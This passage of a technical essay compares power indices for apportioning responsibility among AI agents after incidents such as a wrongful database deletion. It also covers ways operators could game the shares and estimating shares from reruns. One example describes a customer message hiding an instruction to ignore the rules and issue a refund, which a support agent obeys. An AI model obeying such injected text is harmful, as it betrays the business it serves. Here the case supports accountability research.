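Under Shapley and Banzhaf, the fifth reviewer's share comes entirely from component 1, and the original reviewers keep the same shares. This is fairly reasonable, because the reviewers' route is easier now that it needs three errors out of five instead of three out of four, so the deletion depended less on component 1. Component 1's Deegan-Packel and Holler shares fall by more than half because the number of trios rises from four to ten.

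Component 1 also scores lower on absolute measures, dropping from 11/21 to 1/3 on Coleman's measure and from 1/3 to 1/4 on degree of responsibility. Anyone who thinks its responsibility should stay the same must reject the idea that responsibility depends on how easily the harm could have happened without the component.

Only reviewers that err have this effect. If the fifth reviewer had refused, an investigator who counts only the acts that occurred would get the same shares as with four reviewers. Adding copies of a reviewer with a known weakness therefore dilutes component 1's share, while adding competent reviewers doesn't.

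The Owen value offers some protection, because component 1 keeps its half however many reviewers the other group contains. But grouping can break local monotonicity. Holler notes that the popular indices lose this property once groups formed in advance matter. Suppose a server fails at 50 thousand requests, and three agents send 20, 20 and 10 thousand. If the two larger agents run on the same model and form a group, the Owen value gives each of them 1/4 and the smallest agent 1/2.

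### Shifting contributions and adding a gatekeeper

Another test moves part of one component's contribution to another. Suppose five agents contribute 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 units toward a threshold of 8, and the first agent gives one unit to the second, making the contributions 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The first agent's share should not rise, because it now contributes less. But its normalised Banzhaf share rises from 9/19 to 1/2, its Deegan-Packel share from 3/8 to 1/2, and its Holler share from 1/3 to 1/2. This happens because the three small agents together can no longer replace the second agent, so the first two agents split all the responsibility equally. The first agent's Shapley share falls from 11/20 to 1/2, and Kaniovski and Kurz note that the Shapley index is immune to this paradox in general.

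The Shapley index does fail the added-blocker test (a blocker is a vetoer). Suppose any deletion in the running case also required a gatekeeper to unlock the database, and the gatekeeper wrongly did so. Component 1 and the reviewers still stand in the same relation to each other, so the ratio between their shares should not change.

| Index | Component 1 | Each reviewer | Gatekeeper | Ratio of component 1 to a reviewer, before | after |
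|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 6 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 0.250 | 0.068 | 0.477 | 11 to 3 | 11 to 3 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Holler | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The Banzhaf and Holler ratios stay the same because adding the gatekeeper to every coalition doesn't change how often the others are critical or how many minimal coalitions they belong to. The Shapley and Deegan-Packel ratios can change because those indices weight coalitions by size, and every coalition now has one more member. Machover calls this change a "flagrant violation" by the Shapley index. The ratio can also move the other way. If a harm requires agent 1 and at least one of agents 2 and 3, agent 1's Shapley share is four times agent 2's, and adding a gatekeeper makes it five times.

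This doesn't affect a maintainer deciding what to inspect first, because component 1 still ranks above the reviewers. But an operator who pays according to the ratio can fairly object.

### What an operator could exploit

Some of these failures reward an operator for contributing more to a harm. Suppose five agents send the server 35, 15, 15, 15 and 15 thousand requests, and the failure costs $90,000. If the operator of one of the smaller agents had raised its traffic to 20 thousand, its bill would have changed as follows:

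| Index | Bill at 15 thousand | Bill at 20 thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $13,500 | $18,000 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | $13,846 | $18,000 |
| Deegan-Packel | $16,071 | $13,500 |
| Holler | $16,364 | $12,000 |

An operator would have to know the threshold and the other agents' traffic in advance to profit from this, from a takeover, or from reversing the shift between the first two agents. In the reversal, the first agent would take a unit from the second and so cut its own Holler share from 1/2 to 1/3. Under the Banzhaf index, the gain is usually too small to justify the effort. In the takeover with seven parties, the largest party would save about $540 on a $90,000 loss.

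Descriptions are easier to manipulate because an operator can argue for one after the incident. Under Holler's index, an operator who ran all four reviewers would owe $83,077 if they counted separately but $45,000 if they counted as a panel. Under Shapley, the same operator would want them counted separately, because it would then owe $36,000. Component 1's operator would want the opposite in both cases. That operator would also gain under Shapley by describing its agent as a planner and an executor, and under every index by listing a gatekeeper that another company runs.

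Adding reviewers that are easy to mislead takes more planning, but it works under all four indices. With ten erring reviewers and a rule that still requires any three approvals, component 1's Shapley share is only 3/11. Raising the number of required approvals along with the number of reviewers removes most of the benefit and also makes the database safer. If four of five reviewers must approve, component 1's share is 2/3, higher than with three of four.

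Operators can agree on a list of components, and on rules for grouping copies and retries, before anything goes wrong, when none of them knows which description will give it the smallest share of responsibility. If no such list exists, the investigator can compute the shares under each description that the logs support and ask for evidence from any operator that insists on the one that minimizes its own share.

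## Apportioning when decisions come in sequence or depend on chance

Even if we agree on a list of components, working from that list alone means treating them as a committee whose members all vote at once. Many groups of agents work more like a pipeline, in which a later component sees what earlier ones did and may be able to repair their mistakes. It might also act differently if it received the same input again.

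Suppose that the reviewers in the running case vote one after another, and that reviewers 3, 4 and 5 copy whatever reviewer 2 does. All five components err, as before. But a refusal by reviewer 2 would now have led to three more refusals, so component 1 and reviewer 2 could have saved the database without the others' help. Without reviewer 2, it would still have taken component 1 and two of the other reviewers. The minimal preventing sets are therefore {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {1, 4, 5}, which give these shares:

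| Index | Component 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewers 3 to 5, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 13/20 (0.650) | 3/20 (0.150) | 1/15 (0.067) |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 6/11 (0.545) | 2/11 (0.182) | 1/11 (0.091) |
| Deegan-Packel | 3/8 (0.375) | 1/8 (0.125) | 1/6 (0.167) |
| Holler | 4/11 (0.364) | 1/11 (0.091) | 2/11 (0.182) |

If nobody copied, every reviewer would get 1/10 under Shapley, 3/23 under Banzhaf, and 1/6 under Deegan-Packel and Holler. The copying raises reviewer 2's share under Shapley and Banzhaf, which is reasonable. Under Deegan-Packel and Holler, reviewer 2 gets less than the reviewers that followed it, because it belongs to only one minimal set and each follower belongs to two. If we list the sets that could have caused the deletion, reviewer 2 ranks above its followers, but Holler's index again ranks component 1 last.

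These shares depend on what reviewers 3 to 5 would have done if reviewer 2 had refused, and a record of the votes doesn't contain that information. The formal models of sequential decisions differ mainly in how they supply it.

### Responsibility in game trees

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, represent the possible courses of events as a tree. Each branching point belongs to one agent or to chance, and the tree also records which points an agent cannot tell apart. The paper defines three ways in which a coalition can be responsible for a harm:

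- **Forward responsibility:** from the start, the coalition could have guaranteed that the harm would not occur, whatever the other agents did.
- **Strategic backward responsibility:** at some point in the actual course of events, the coalition could still have guaranteed this, given what its members knew.
- **Causal backward responsibility:** the coalition would have avoided the harm by acting differently, if chance had fallen as it did and the others had kept to their strategies. A strategy includes how an agent would have responded to events that did not happen.

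In each case, only minimal coalitions count as responsible. A coalition has the value 1 if it contains a responsible coalition and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value then divides the total among the agents.

One of the paper's examples involves three prison guards. Guard 1 can load a gun, and guard 2 can fire it without knowing whether it is loaded. Guard 3 sees what both of them do and has another gun, already loaded. Guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 shoots the prisoner dead. The causal shares depend on whether guard 3 would have fired anyway or fired only because guard 1 had loaded the first gun and guard 3 wanted to finish the job.

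| Guard | Forward | Strategic backward | Causal, guard 3 fires regardless | Causal, guard 3 finishes the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The choice of definition matters more here than the choice of index. Guard 3's forward share is 2/3 under Shapley, 3/5 under Banzhaf and 1/2 under both Deegan-Packel and Holler, but the Shapley share ranges from 1/2 to 1 as the definition and guard 3's strategy change. The last two columns describe the same visible events, so an investigator who wants to hold one agent responsible for provoking another has to find out how the second would have behaved if the first had acted differently, which may require reruns.

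Chockler and Halpern's firing squad shows how the definitions treat a lack of knowledge. None of the ten marksmen knows who has the live bullet, so only all ten together could have been sure of saving the prisoner. Each marksman's forward and strategic shares are therefore both 1/10, while the marksman with the live bullet has a causal share of 1. The strategic shares match Chockler and Halpern's degrees of blame, and the causal share matches their degree of responsibility.

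However, the model assumes that members of a coalition share what they know. If one reviewer could see that the database was live and another could not, the model assumes that a coalition of the two can act on that knowledge. This is reasonable if the reviewers could exchange messages. Otherwise, under the strategic definition, they are responsible for failing to use information that one of them had no way to obtain.

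Baier and colleagues link the forward and strategic definitions for cases where no agent forgets what it saw and did. They prove that in such cases a coalition can guarantee safety from the start if and only if every path to the harm contains a point from which the coalition could still have guaranteed safety. A designer could therefore find such coalitions by studying failures one at a time, but would have to cover every possible failure.

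The causal definition applies the but-for test to sets of agents, so it divides responsibility for a leak equally between two agents that posted the same file, even if the second post exposed nothing new. The paper defends this kind of result by arguing that responsibility should depend only on agents' decisions, and that the failure of a second attempt is not a decision. This argument is more convincing as a way to assign blame than as a way to determine who caused the leak.

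Checking whether a given coalition is responsible takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. But the tree can be enormous, since forty yes-or-no decisions in a row create about a trillion paths.

### Responsibility in transition systems

A transition system, which consists of states and the permitted moves between them, avoids some of this growth by merging situations that have the same possible futures. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche et al., 2024) assigns responsibility to states, each representing a point where the system could have continued differently.

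Their example is a railway with three switches. The first sends a train to the second or the third, and each of those can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished line. The train goes from the first switch to the second and then onto the unfinished line. To find a coalition's value, we let its switches be set freely and keep any other switches on the train's actual path as they were. The coalition's value is 1 if it can prevent the accident.

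The third switch was never used, so nobody observed what it would have done. The optimistic version of the method assumes that such states would have helped to prevent the accident, and the pessimistic version assumes that they would have tried to cause it. In the optimistic version, either the first or the second switch could have saved the train alone. In the pessimistic version, the second could still have done so, but the first would have needed the third. Adding Deegan-Packel and Holler to the comparison gives:

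| Version and index | First switch | Second switch | Third switch (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, all four indices | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pessimistic, Shapley | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Pessimistic, Banzhaf (normalised) | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Pessimistic, Deegan-Packel | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Pessimistic, Holler | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Baier and colleagues defend the third switch's positive share by arguing that the first switch could avoid the accident only in combination with the third. Such a share is useful for deciding which switches to inspect, but it is hard to accept as a division of responsibility for an accident in which the third switch did nothing. Holler's index even gives the third switch as large a share as the switch that sent the train onto the unfinished line.

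If a router in an AI system chose one agent over another, an investigator can test the unused agent instead of assuming that it would or would not have avoided the harm. Suppose the unused agent would have avoided the harm with probability $p$. If we treat this as a chance event and use the Shapley value, the router's share of responsibility is $p/2$, the chosen agent's is $1 - p/2$, and the unused agent's is zero. With $p = 0.4$, the router's share is 0.2 and the chosen agent's is 0.8.

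The paper covers every index that weights a coalition's marginal effects only by the coalition's size, with weights that sum to one. This family includes Shapley and the absolute Banzhaf index but not Deegan-Packel or Holler. In the optimistic version, each of these indices gives the same score to every state that could have prevented the harm alone, and zero to every other state. If there are $w$ such states, the scores are

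$$\text{Shapley} = \frac{1}{w}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf} = \frac{1}{2^{\,w-1}}.$$

Replacing Shapley with Banzhaf therefore changes the sum of the scores, but not the shares once the scores are scaled to sum to 1. With ten such states, the Shapley scores sum to 1, while the Banzhaf scores are 1/512 each and sum to about 0.02. An investigator who reads unscaled Banzhaf scores as shares would conclude that almost nobody was responsible, even though any one of ten decisions could have prevented the accident.

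The optimistic version is also much easier to compute, because it only requires checking each state on the observed path. This takes polynomial time for every index in the family. In the pessimistic version with Shapley, deciding whether a state has any share is NP-complete, and computing the share is #P-complete, as hard as counting the routes that visit every city exactly once. Nobody knows an efficient method for either. This matters only when the model has many states, since with five components it is easy to list all 32 coalitions.

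These results concern safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to properties that require something good to happen. If a backup must run at least once, the optimistic version remains easy to compute, and a state still has a share of responsibility only if it could have ensured the backup on its own. If a monitor must check a system again and again, it may take two states together to ensure this. One might lead to a check and the other back to the start, so changing either alone would produce at most one more check.

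For such recurring requirements, states that share responsibility in the optimistic version can have unequal shares, so the choice of index matters again. Suppose either state c alone or states a and b together could have kept the monitor running. State c gets 2/3 under Shapley, 3/5 under Banzhaf, 1/2 under Deegan-Packel and 1/3 under Holler. Finding which states have a positive share still takes only polynomial time.

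### Blame as a missed improvement

A yes-or-no property cannot describe a group of agents that merely did badly. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, measure blame by how much better the result could have been. Let $J$ be the expected total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The value of a coalition $S$ is

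$$\Delta_S = J(\text{best behaviour for } S,\ \text{actual behaviour of the others}) - J(\text{actual behaviour of all}).$$

This is the improvement that $S$ could have made while everyone else behaved as they did. For the full group, it is the total inefficiency to explain.

The paper compares five ways to turn these values into blame, including Shapley and the absolute Banzhaf index. Marginal contribution gives each agent the $\Delta_S$ of the coalition containing only that agent, like leave-one-out with an ideal replacement. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than the amount by which it could have improved the result. Average participation, which the researchers invented, splits each $\Delta_S$ equally among the members of $S$ that make a difference to at least one coalition, then averages over all nonempty coalitions.

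| Property | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the inefficiency | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Total blame equals the inefficiency | no | no | yes | no | weaker version |
| No group gets more blame than it could have improved the result | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Agents with equal effects get equal blame | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
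| An agent with no effect gets no blame | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blame never falls when an agent's effect on every coalition rises or stays the same | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| An agent never gets more blame for improving the result | no | yes | no | no | weaker version |

The last property, performance monotonicity, seems hard to give up, but the researchers prove that no method can combine it with equal treatment, zero blame for agents with no effect, and blame that adds up to the inefficiency. Their proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2. The system earns 0 if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. It earns 0.9 otherwise.

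Suppose both agents choose 0. Either could have raised the reward from 0 to 2 by choosing 2, so they split the blame equally, at 1 each. Now suppose that agent 1 chooses 1 instead, raising the reward to 0.9. Agent 2 can no longer improve the result, because every combination in which agent 1 chooses 1 earns 0.9. Agent 2 therefore gets no blame, and agent 1 gets all of the remaining 1.1, which is more than it got before, even though it improved the result.

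The Shapley value has this defect because it satisfies the other three conditions. In a pipeline, an early agent might replace a disastrous plan with a mediocre one that later agents can't fix. The loss is smaller, but the early agent's operator may owe more. Whether this is unfair depends on what the payment is for. The larger payment correctly reflects that no other agent could have repaired the mediocre plan, but it gives the operator a reason to prefer the disastrous one.

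Triantafyllou and colleagues observed the same defect in a simulation in which one agent steers across a grid of 64 cells and a second can override it for a small penalty. The second agent plans its interventions based on how reliable it believes the first to be. It performs best when that belief is correct. Marginal contribution and average participation gave it the least blame in that case, but Shapley and Banzhaf did not.

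Another experiment tested how much blame the methods assign when agents must coordinate. Four agents with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 repeatedly choose between two levels of a graph. They earn a reward at each step if the agents on the lower level have enough combined weight, but all four always choose the upper level. The table shows total blame as a percentage of the inefficiency, which follows from the weights and thresholds.

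| Weight needed | Fewest agents needed | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 125% | 33% |
| 9 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 10 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

Marginal contribution assigns blame for four times the total harm when any one of the agents could have fixed the problem, and assigns none when fixing it took two. Average participation never assigns more than the total harm, but it leaves most of the harm unassigned when agents had to coordinate to prevent it. In the running case, it would assign 0.103 to component 1 and 0.063 to each reviewer, leaving about 65% unassigned. Scaling these numbers to sum to one gives component 1 only 0.29, compared with 0.6 under Shapley, because average participation also blames unnecessary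 members of a coalition.

Blaming agents for missed improvements can also conflict with rules of conduct. The paper describes two drivers who collide at a junction. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash, while the other drove legally but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A measure based on available improvement assigns more blame to the law-abiding driver. An investigator can prevent this by comparing what each agent did only with alternatives that its rules allowed. A reviewer that could have saved the database only by stealing another agent's credentials should not be blamed for not doing so.

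When the agents' behaviour is not fully known, an agent may be blamed too much. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an agent should never get more blame than it would if its behaviour were fully known. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, computing Shapley blame from a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically blamed an agent too much. Assigning the lowest blame compatible with the evidence avoided this, but the total blame assigned fell as uncertainty grew.

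### When the outcome depends on chance

The same actions can lead to harm on one occasion and not on another. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, define a coalition's value as the lowest probability of harm the other agents could have achieved while the coalition's members kept their actual strategies. The Shapley value then divides the difference between the probability of harm under everyone's actual strategies and the lowest probability all the agents could have achieved together.

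In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop vehicle 1 with probability 0.2 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.6. They crash unless at least one stops.

| Vehicles that keep their actual behaviour | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.12 |
| vehicle 1 | 0.6 |
| vehicle 2 | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

Vehicle 1's responsibility is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.64. Vehicle 2's is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, or 0.24. Together they bear 0.88 rather than 1, because the probability of a crash would still have been 0.12 if both had braked. Vehicle 1 bears more because its braking would have reduced the probability of a crash more than vehicle 2's.

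This is reasonable if the road caused the difference in stopping ability. But if the operators chose the brakes, an operator can reduce its responsibility by choosing worse ones. Raising vehicle 1's failure rate from 0.2 to 0.6 would halve its responsibility from 0.64 to 0.32 and raise vehicle 2's from 0.24 to 0.32. The same problem would arise if an operator installed a reviewer that could rarely detect a dangerous command. Treating the choice of brakes or reviewer as an earlier decision in the game, with its own share of responsibility, solves this problem.

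An agent's responsibilities for separate harms may also not sum to its responsibility for the combined harm. Suppose an agent has to use one of two tools, one that corrupts a database and one that leaks it. The agent chooses the first, so its responsibility is 1 for the corruption and 0 for the leak. But its responsibility for "corruption or leak" is 0, because one of the two was unavoidable.

If two harms can't both occur, the total responsibility for the outcome "one or the other occurs" is at most the sum of the totals for each harm, because the minimum probabilities of the two harms, found separately, add up to no more than the minimum probability that either occurs. The inequality can fail for an individual agent. Suppose agent 1 grants access, and agent 2 must then corrupt the database or leak it. Agent 2 corrupts it, so each agent's responsibility is 1/2 for the corruption and 0 for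 the leak. For "corruption or leak", agent 1's responsibility is 1 and agent 2's is 0. An investigator should therefore decide whether to treat the harms separately before computing any shares.

Mu and Najib's strategies depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. For language-model agents, the state would have to include everything in their context that affects their choices, which makes an exact calculation impractical for most real systems.

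### Agents that share a base model

Chance can also affect several components together, but the absolute Banzhaf index treats their errors as independent coin flips. The philosophers Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens developed a measure of voting power that drops this assumption. It compares how probable the outcome is if we make a voter vote yes with how probable it is if we make them vote no, including the vote's influence on other voters. If votes are independent and equally likely to go either way, the measure reduces to the absolute Banzhaf index.

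In the running case, suppose component 1 behaves correctly, so the deletion requires three approvals from four reviewers. Each reviewer is equally likely to approve or refuse. The table compares independent reviewers with two kinds of dependence. In the last row, a shared base model gives all four the same answer 80% of the time, and otherwise they decide independently.

| How the reviewers depend on one another | Reviewer 2 | Reviewers 3 to 5, each | Base model's shared answer |
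|---|---|---|---|
| They decide independently | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| Reviewers 3 to 5 copy reviewer 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| They share a base model | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.8 |

Four reviewers may vote identically because the others copy reviewer 2 or because all four share a model. Changing reviewer 2's vote changes the others' votes if they are copying it, but if the agreement comes from a shared model, changing one reviewer's vote leaves the others as they were, and each reviewer usually makes no difference to the outcome. Correlated votes alone therefore don't show who influenced whom. An investigator would have to change one reviewer's answer and see whether the others change theirs.

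If the base model is responsible for the shared error, the investigator can list it as a component. Suppose that all five components err as in the original running case, that a sound base model would have made all four reviewers refuse, and that each reviewer could also have refused despite the flaw. Under Shapley, the base model gets 1/10, each reviewer's share falls from 1/10 to 1/20, and component 1's rises from 3/5 to 7/10. Component 1's share rises because there are now more ways to make the reviewers refuse, but all of them still work only if component 1 behaves correctly.

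### Reasons for choosing an index

Several of these papers justify their definition of a coalition's value more carefully than their choice of index. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* adopts Shapley for "its familiarity and its canonicity". That paper and Baier and colleagues' 2025 extension to properties beyond safety both object that degrees of responsibility ignore how many coalitions an agent or state matters in. This is a reason to count all such coalitions, but not a reason to prefer Shapley to Banzhaf, which also counts them.

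The 2024 paper on railway switches does not choose among its family of indices, but notes that only Shapley always makes the scores sum to one. Mu and Najib justify Shapley by its formal properties and its wide use in other fields, but say they do not consider their account definitive. Beisbart and Bovens argue for a new measure because the Banzhaf index misrepresents voters who influence one another.

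Triantafyllou and colleagues make the most direct comparison and conclude that there is "no single best choice". Their impossibility result means an investigator must choose between shares that add up to the whole loss and shares that never rise because an agent did better. Dividing a bill requires the first, while training or rewarding agents is a good reason to prefer the second.

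## Estimating the shares from logs and reruns of language-model agents

So far, we have known exactly which coalitions delete the database. After a real incident, an investigator has a log and perhaps a copy of the system for rerunning the task with some components replaced. Each rerun tests one coalition, and every extra component doubles the number of coalitions, from 32 with five components to about a million with twenty. Language models also behave differently from run to run, so a single rerun may give the wrong answer about a coalition.

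### Sampling coalitions instead of listing them

Permutation sampling estimates the Shapley value by drawing random orders of arrival. If the order is 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the investigator starts with a baseline in place of every component, restores the actual behaviour of component 3, then of component 1, and so on, and reruns the system at each stage. Each component gets credit for the change that follows its arrival. In the running case, restoring component 3 alone has no effect, but adding component 1 leads to the deletion of the database, so component 1 gets all the credit for this order. Its average credit over many orders approaches its Shapley value.

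If every rerun gives the right answer, the standard error of component 1's share after 100 sampled orders is about 0.05. Those orders take up to 600 reruns, so with five components, testing each of the 32 coalitions several times takes fewer reruns. But for a yes-or-no harm that added members can't undo, the standard error after 100 orders is at most 0.05 for any number of components. With twenty components, about 2,100 reruns can therefore replace the roughly one million needed to test every coalition once.

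The Banzhaf index allows a simpler method, which Wang and Jia (2022) developed in *Data Banzhaf* for scoring training data. The investigator flips a fair coin for each component to decide whether it keeps its actual behaviour, reruns the system, and repeats. A component's estimated score is the frequency of harm in the reruns where it kept its behaviour minus the frequency in the others. In the running case, all 16 coalitions with component 1 delete the database and 5 of the 16 without it do, so its score is 11/16. Reviewer 2's score is 12/16 − 9/16 = 3/16. Because every rerun helps to estimate every component's score, this method needs fewer reruns for a given accuracy than sampling separately for each component, by a factor of about $n$. Wang and Jia prove that the same subtraction cannot give the Shapley value, however the coalitions are drawn.

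Neither method works for the Deegan-Packel and Holler indices, because these indices need a list of the minimal winning coalitions. To confirm that {2, 3, 4} is minimal, the investigator has to test it and the three pairs inside it. To confirm that the list is complete, they also have to rule out every other candidate. If reruns never err and added members never undo the harm, 11 tests are enough for the running case, one for each of the five minimal coalitions and one for each of the six pairs of reviewers. But if any ten of twenty components are enough to cause a harm, the list has 184,756 minimal coalitions.

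Random draws of coalitions can easily miss the minimal ones. In the version with eight reviewers, {1} is one of 512 coalitions, so 100 random draws would miss it 82% of the time. An investigator who relied on draws that missed it would conclude that component 1 belonged to no minimal coalition and give it a share of zero, although it can delete the database alone.

### What one misjudged rerun can do

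Suppose the investigator tests each coalition in the running case once and misclassifies one. In the first version, a database lock happens to block component 1's order, so {1} looks like a losing coalition. In the second, an unrelated cleanup job deletes the database while only reviewer 2's approval is in place, so {2} looks like a winning coalition. The table shows the estimated shares of component 1 and reviewer 2, in that order.

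| Index | No mistake | {1} judged losing | {2} judged winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.600, 0.100 | 0.400, 0.150 | 0.550, 0.300 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 0.478, 0.130 | 0.385, 0.154 | 0.500, 0.200 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.200, 0.200 | 0.250, 0.188 | 0.333, 0.333 |
| Holler | 0.077, 0.231 | 0.200, 0.200 | 0.200, 0.200 |

Either mistake changes several entries in the list of minimal coalitions. If {1} seems to lose, the four pairs of component 1 and one reviewer appear minimal, and the list grows from five coalitions to eight. If {2} seems to win, a search that starts with small coalitions skips every larger coalition that contains reviewer 2, and the list shrinks to {1}, {2} and {3, 4, 5}.

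The Shapley shares also change a lot, because Shapley gives a coalition of one a weight of 1/5, while Banzhaf gives it 1/16. With so few components, Shapley is no more robust than Deegan-Packel to a mistake about whether a single component can act alone. In larger systems, wrongly believing that a component can act alone can lower its share under the minimal-coalition indices, when it should raise it. For example, if we make this mistake about reviewer 2's ability to delete the database in a system with eight reviewers, its share falls from 0.12 to 0.03 under Deegan-Packel and from 0.12 to 0.01 under Holler. The same mistake raises its Shapley share from 0.08 to 0.19 and barely changes its absolute Banzhaf score.

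Repeating each test helps, but the number of repetitions needed depends on how close a coalition's success rate is to the threshold. Suppose, as before, that component 1's order gets past the lock in 90% of reruns and three approvals do so in 60%, and that a coalition wins if it succeeds at least half the time. An investigator who goes by the majority of three reruns would misjudge {1} only 3% of the time, but a trio of reviewers 35% of the time. Reducing the error rate for a trio to 5% takes about 65 reruns per trio, and the investigator would still misjudge at least one of the four trios nearly one time in five. Shapley and Banzhaf need no threshold, and averaging the frequencies lets errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

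### Is Banzhaf more robust to noise?

Machine-learning researchers studied this problem earlier, when they tried to rank training examples by how much each one improves a model. Training is random, so repeating it changes the measured values. Wang and Jia trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with five random seeds and compared the resulting rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings were almost unrelated from run to run.

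They explain the difference with a measure called the safety margin. Suppose one component adds more than another by at least some fixed amount, on average, at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the measured coalition values that could reverse the two in the ranking. Wang and Jia prove that Banzhaf has the largest margin in a family of measures that includes Shapley and leave-one-out. Spreading the weight equally over all coalitions leaves no heavily weighted one for an error to exploit. With the fixed amount set to 1, their formulas give these margins:

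| Components | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

The advantage is therefore slight for five agents, though it is overwhelming for thousands of training examples. The guarantee also covers only the order of the components, whereas dividing a bill depends on the size of their shares. A more stable ranking is also not necessarily more useful. When the researchers tried to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, Banzhaf did best overall, but Shapley was clearly better on some, scoring 0.65 against Banzhaf's 0.47 on a fraud dataset.

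Li and Yu later found in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* that Banzhaf is not always the most robust choice. They studied versions in which each of the other members joins the coalition with probability $w$. Banzhaf is the case $w = 0.5$, and leave-one-out is $w = 1$. Under a simple noise model, the best $w$ depends on whether the presence or the absence of members makes results more variable. For example, if larger groups of agents behave more erratically, an investigator should give more weight to small coalitions. In their experiments, no single $w$ was best across all datasets.

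Rankings can also change with the measure of success. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compares rankings based on accuracy with rankings based on the F1 score, another common measure of a classifier's performance. On seven of eight datasets, the correlation between the two Banzhaf rankings was at least 0.75, while the correlation between the two Shapley rankings ranged from −0.47 to 0.95. On the eighth, the correlation was higher for Shapley (0.67) than for Banzhaf (0.40). An incident investigator faces a similar choice between counting deleted records and estimating their value, and could compute the shares both ways to see whether the ranking changes.

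*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, a May 2026 paper on a simple type of classifier, reports experiments in which adding useless examples to a dataset left the original examples' Banzhaf values unchanged but shifted over 25% of their total Shapley value to the new ones. This is a related advantage of the Banzhaf value, but irrelevant additions are a different kind of noise from random reruns. All of these results also concern training examples, which don't respond to each other as agents do when they exchange messages.

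### Redrawing an agent's decisions

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies a causal model to a recorded run of a language-model agent, with the steps of the run as the components. At each step, the agent receives a history of messages and tool results, the language model samples an action at random, and a tool returns a result. A user-supplied function scores the final outcome between 0 and 1.

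In the paper's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because the agent had already decided to issue it.

The software can change a step by redrawing the action from the same model, forcing a chosen action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, or switching to another model from that step on. To test a single step, it keeps the earlier steps fixed, redraws the action at that step, and lets the agent continue many times. The step's effect is how much the probability of a bad outcome falls.

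This procedure makes an early, harmless step seem to have an effect, because redrawing that step also redraws every later step, including the one that mattered. Shah therefore identifies the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. This is the agent's last chance to avoid the failure by deciding again.

Testing steps one at a time still fails when a harm needs two errors together. If the tester corrects either error and keeps the other in place, the harm disappears, so each error appears fully responsible and the effects sum to about 2. If the tester instead redraws the other step each time, its error usually disappears anyway, so each error appears irrelevant and the effects sum to about 0. The Shapley value averages the two situations and gives each error about 0.5.

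To estimate the shares, the software holds a set of steps, called a coalition, at their actual actions and redraws all the others. The coalition's value is the frequency of a bad outcome. The software samples random orders of the steps in pairs, each order with its reverse, to reduce sampling error. It reruns a coalition each time it comes up, because reusing the old result would hide the randomness and make the confidence intervals too narrow.

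Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known causes. In a three-step model with one decisive step, the method identified that step. In a model whose outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, the method estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The estimates summed to 0.909; the exact total was 0.91.

That total implies that a redrawn step repeats its error 30% of the time, which lets us check the result by hand:

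| Steps held as they were | Probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| neither error | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
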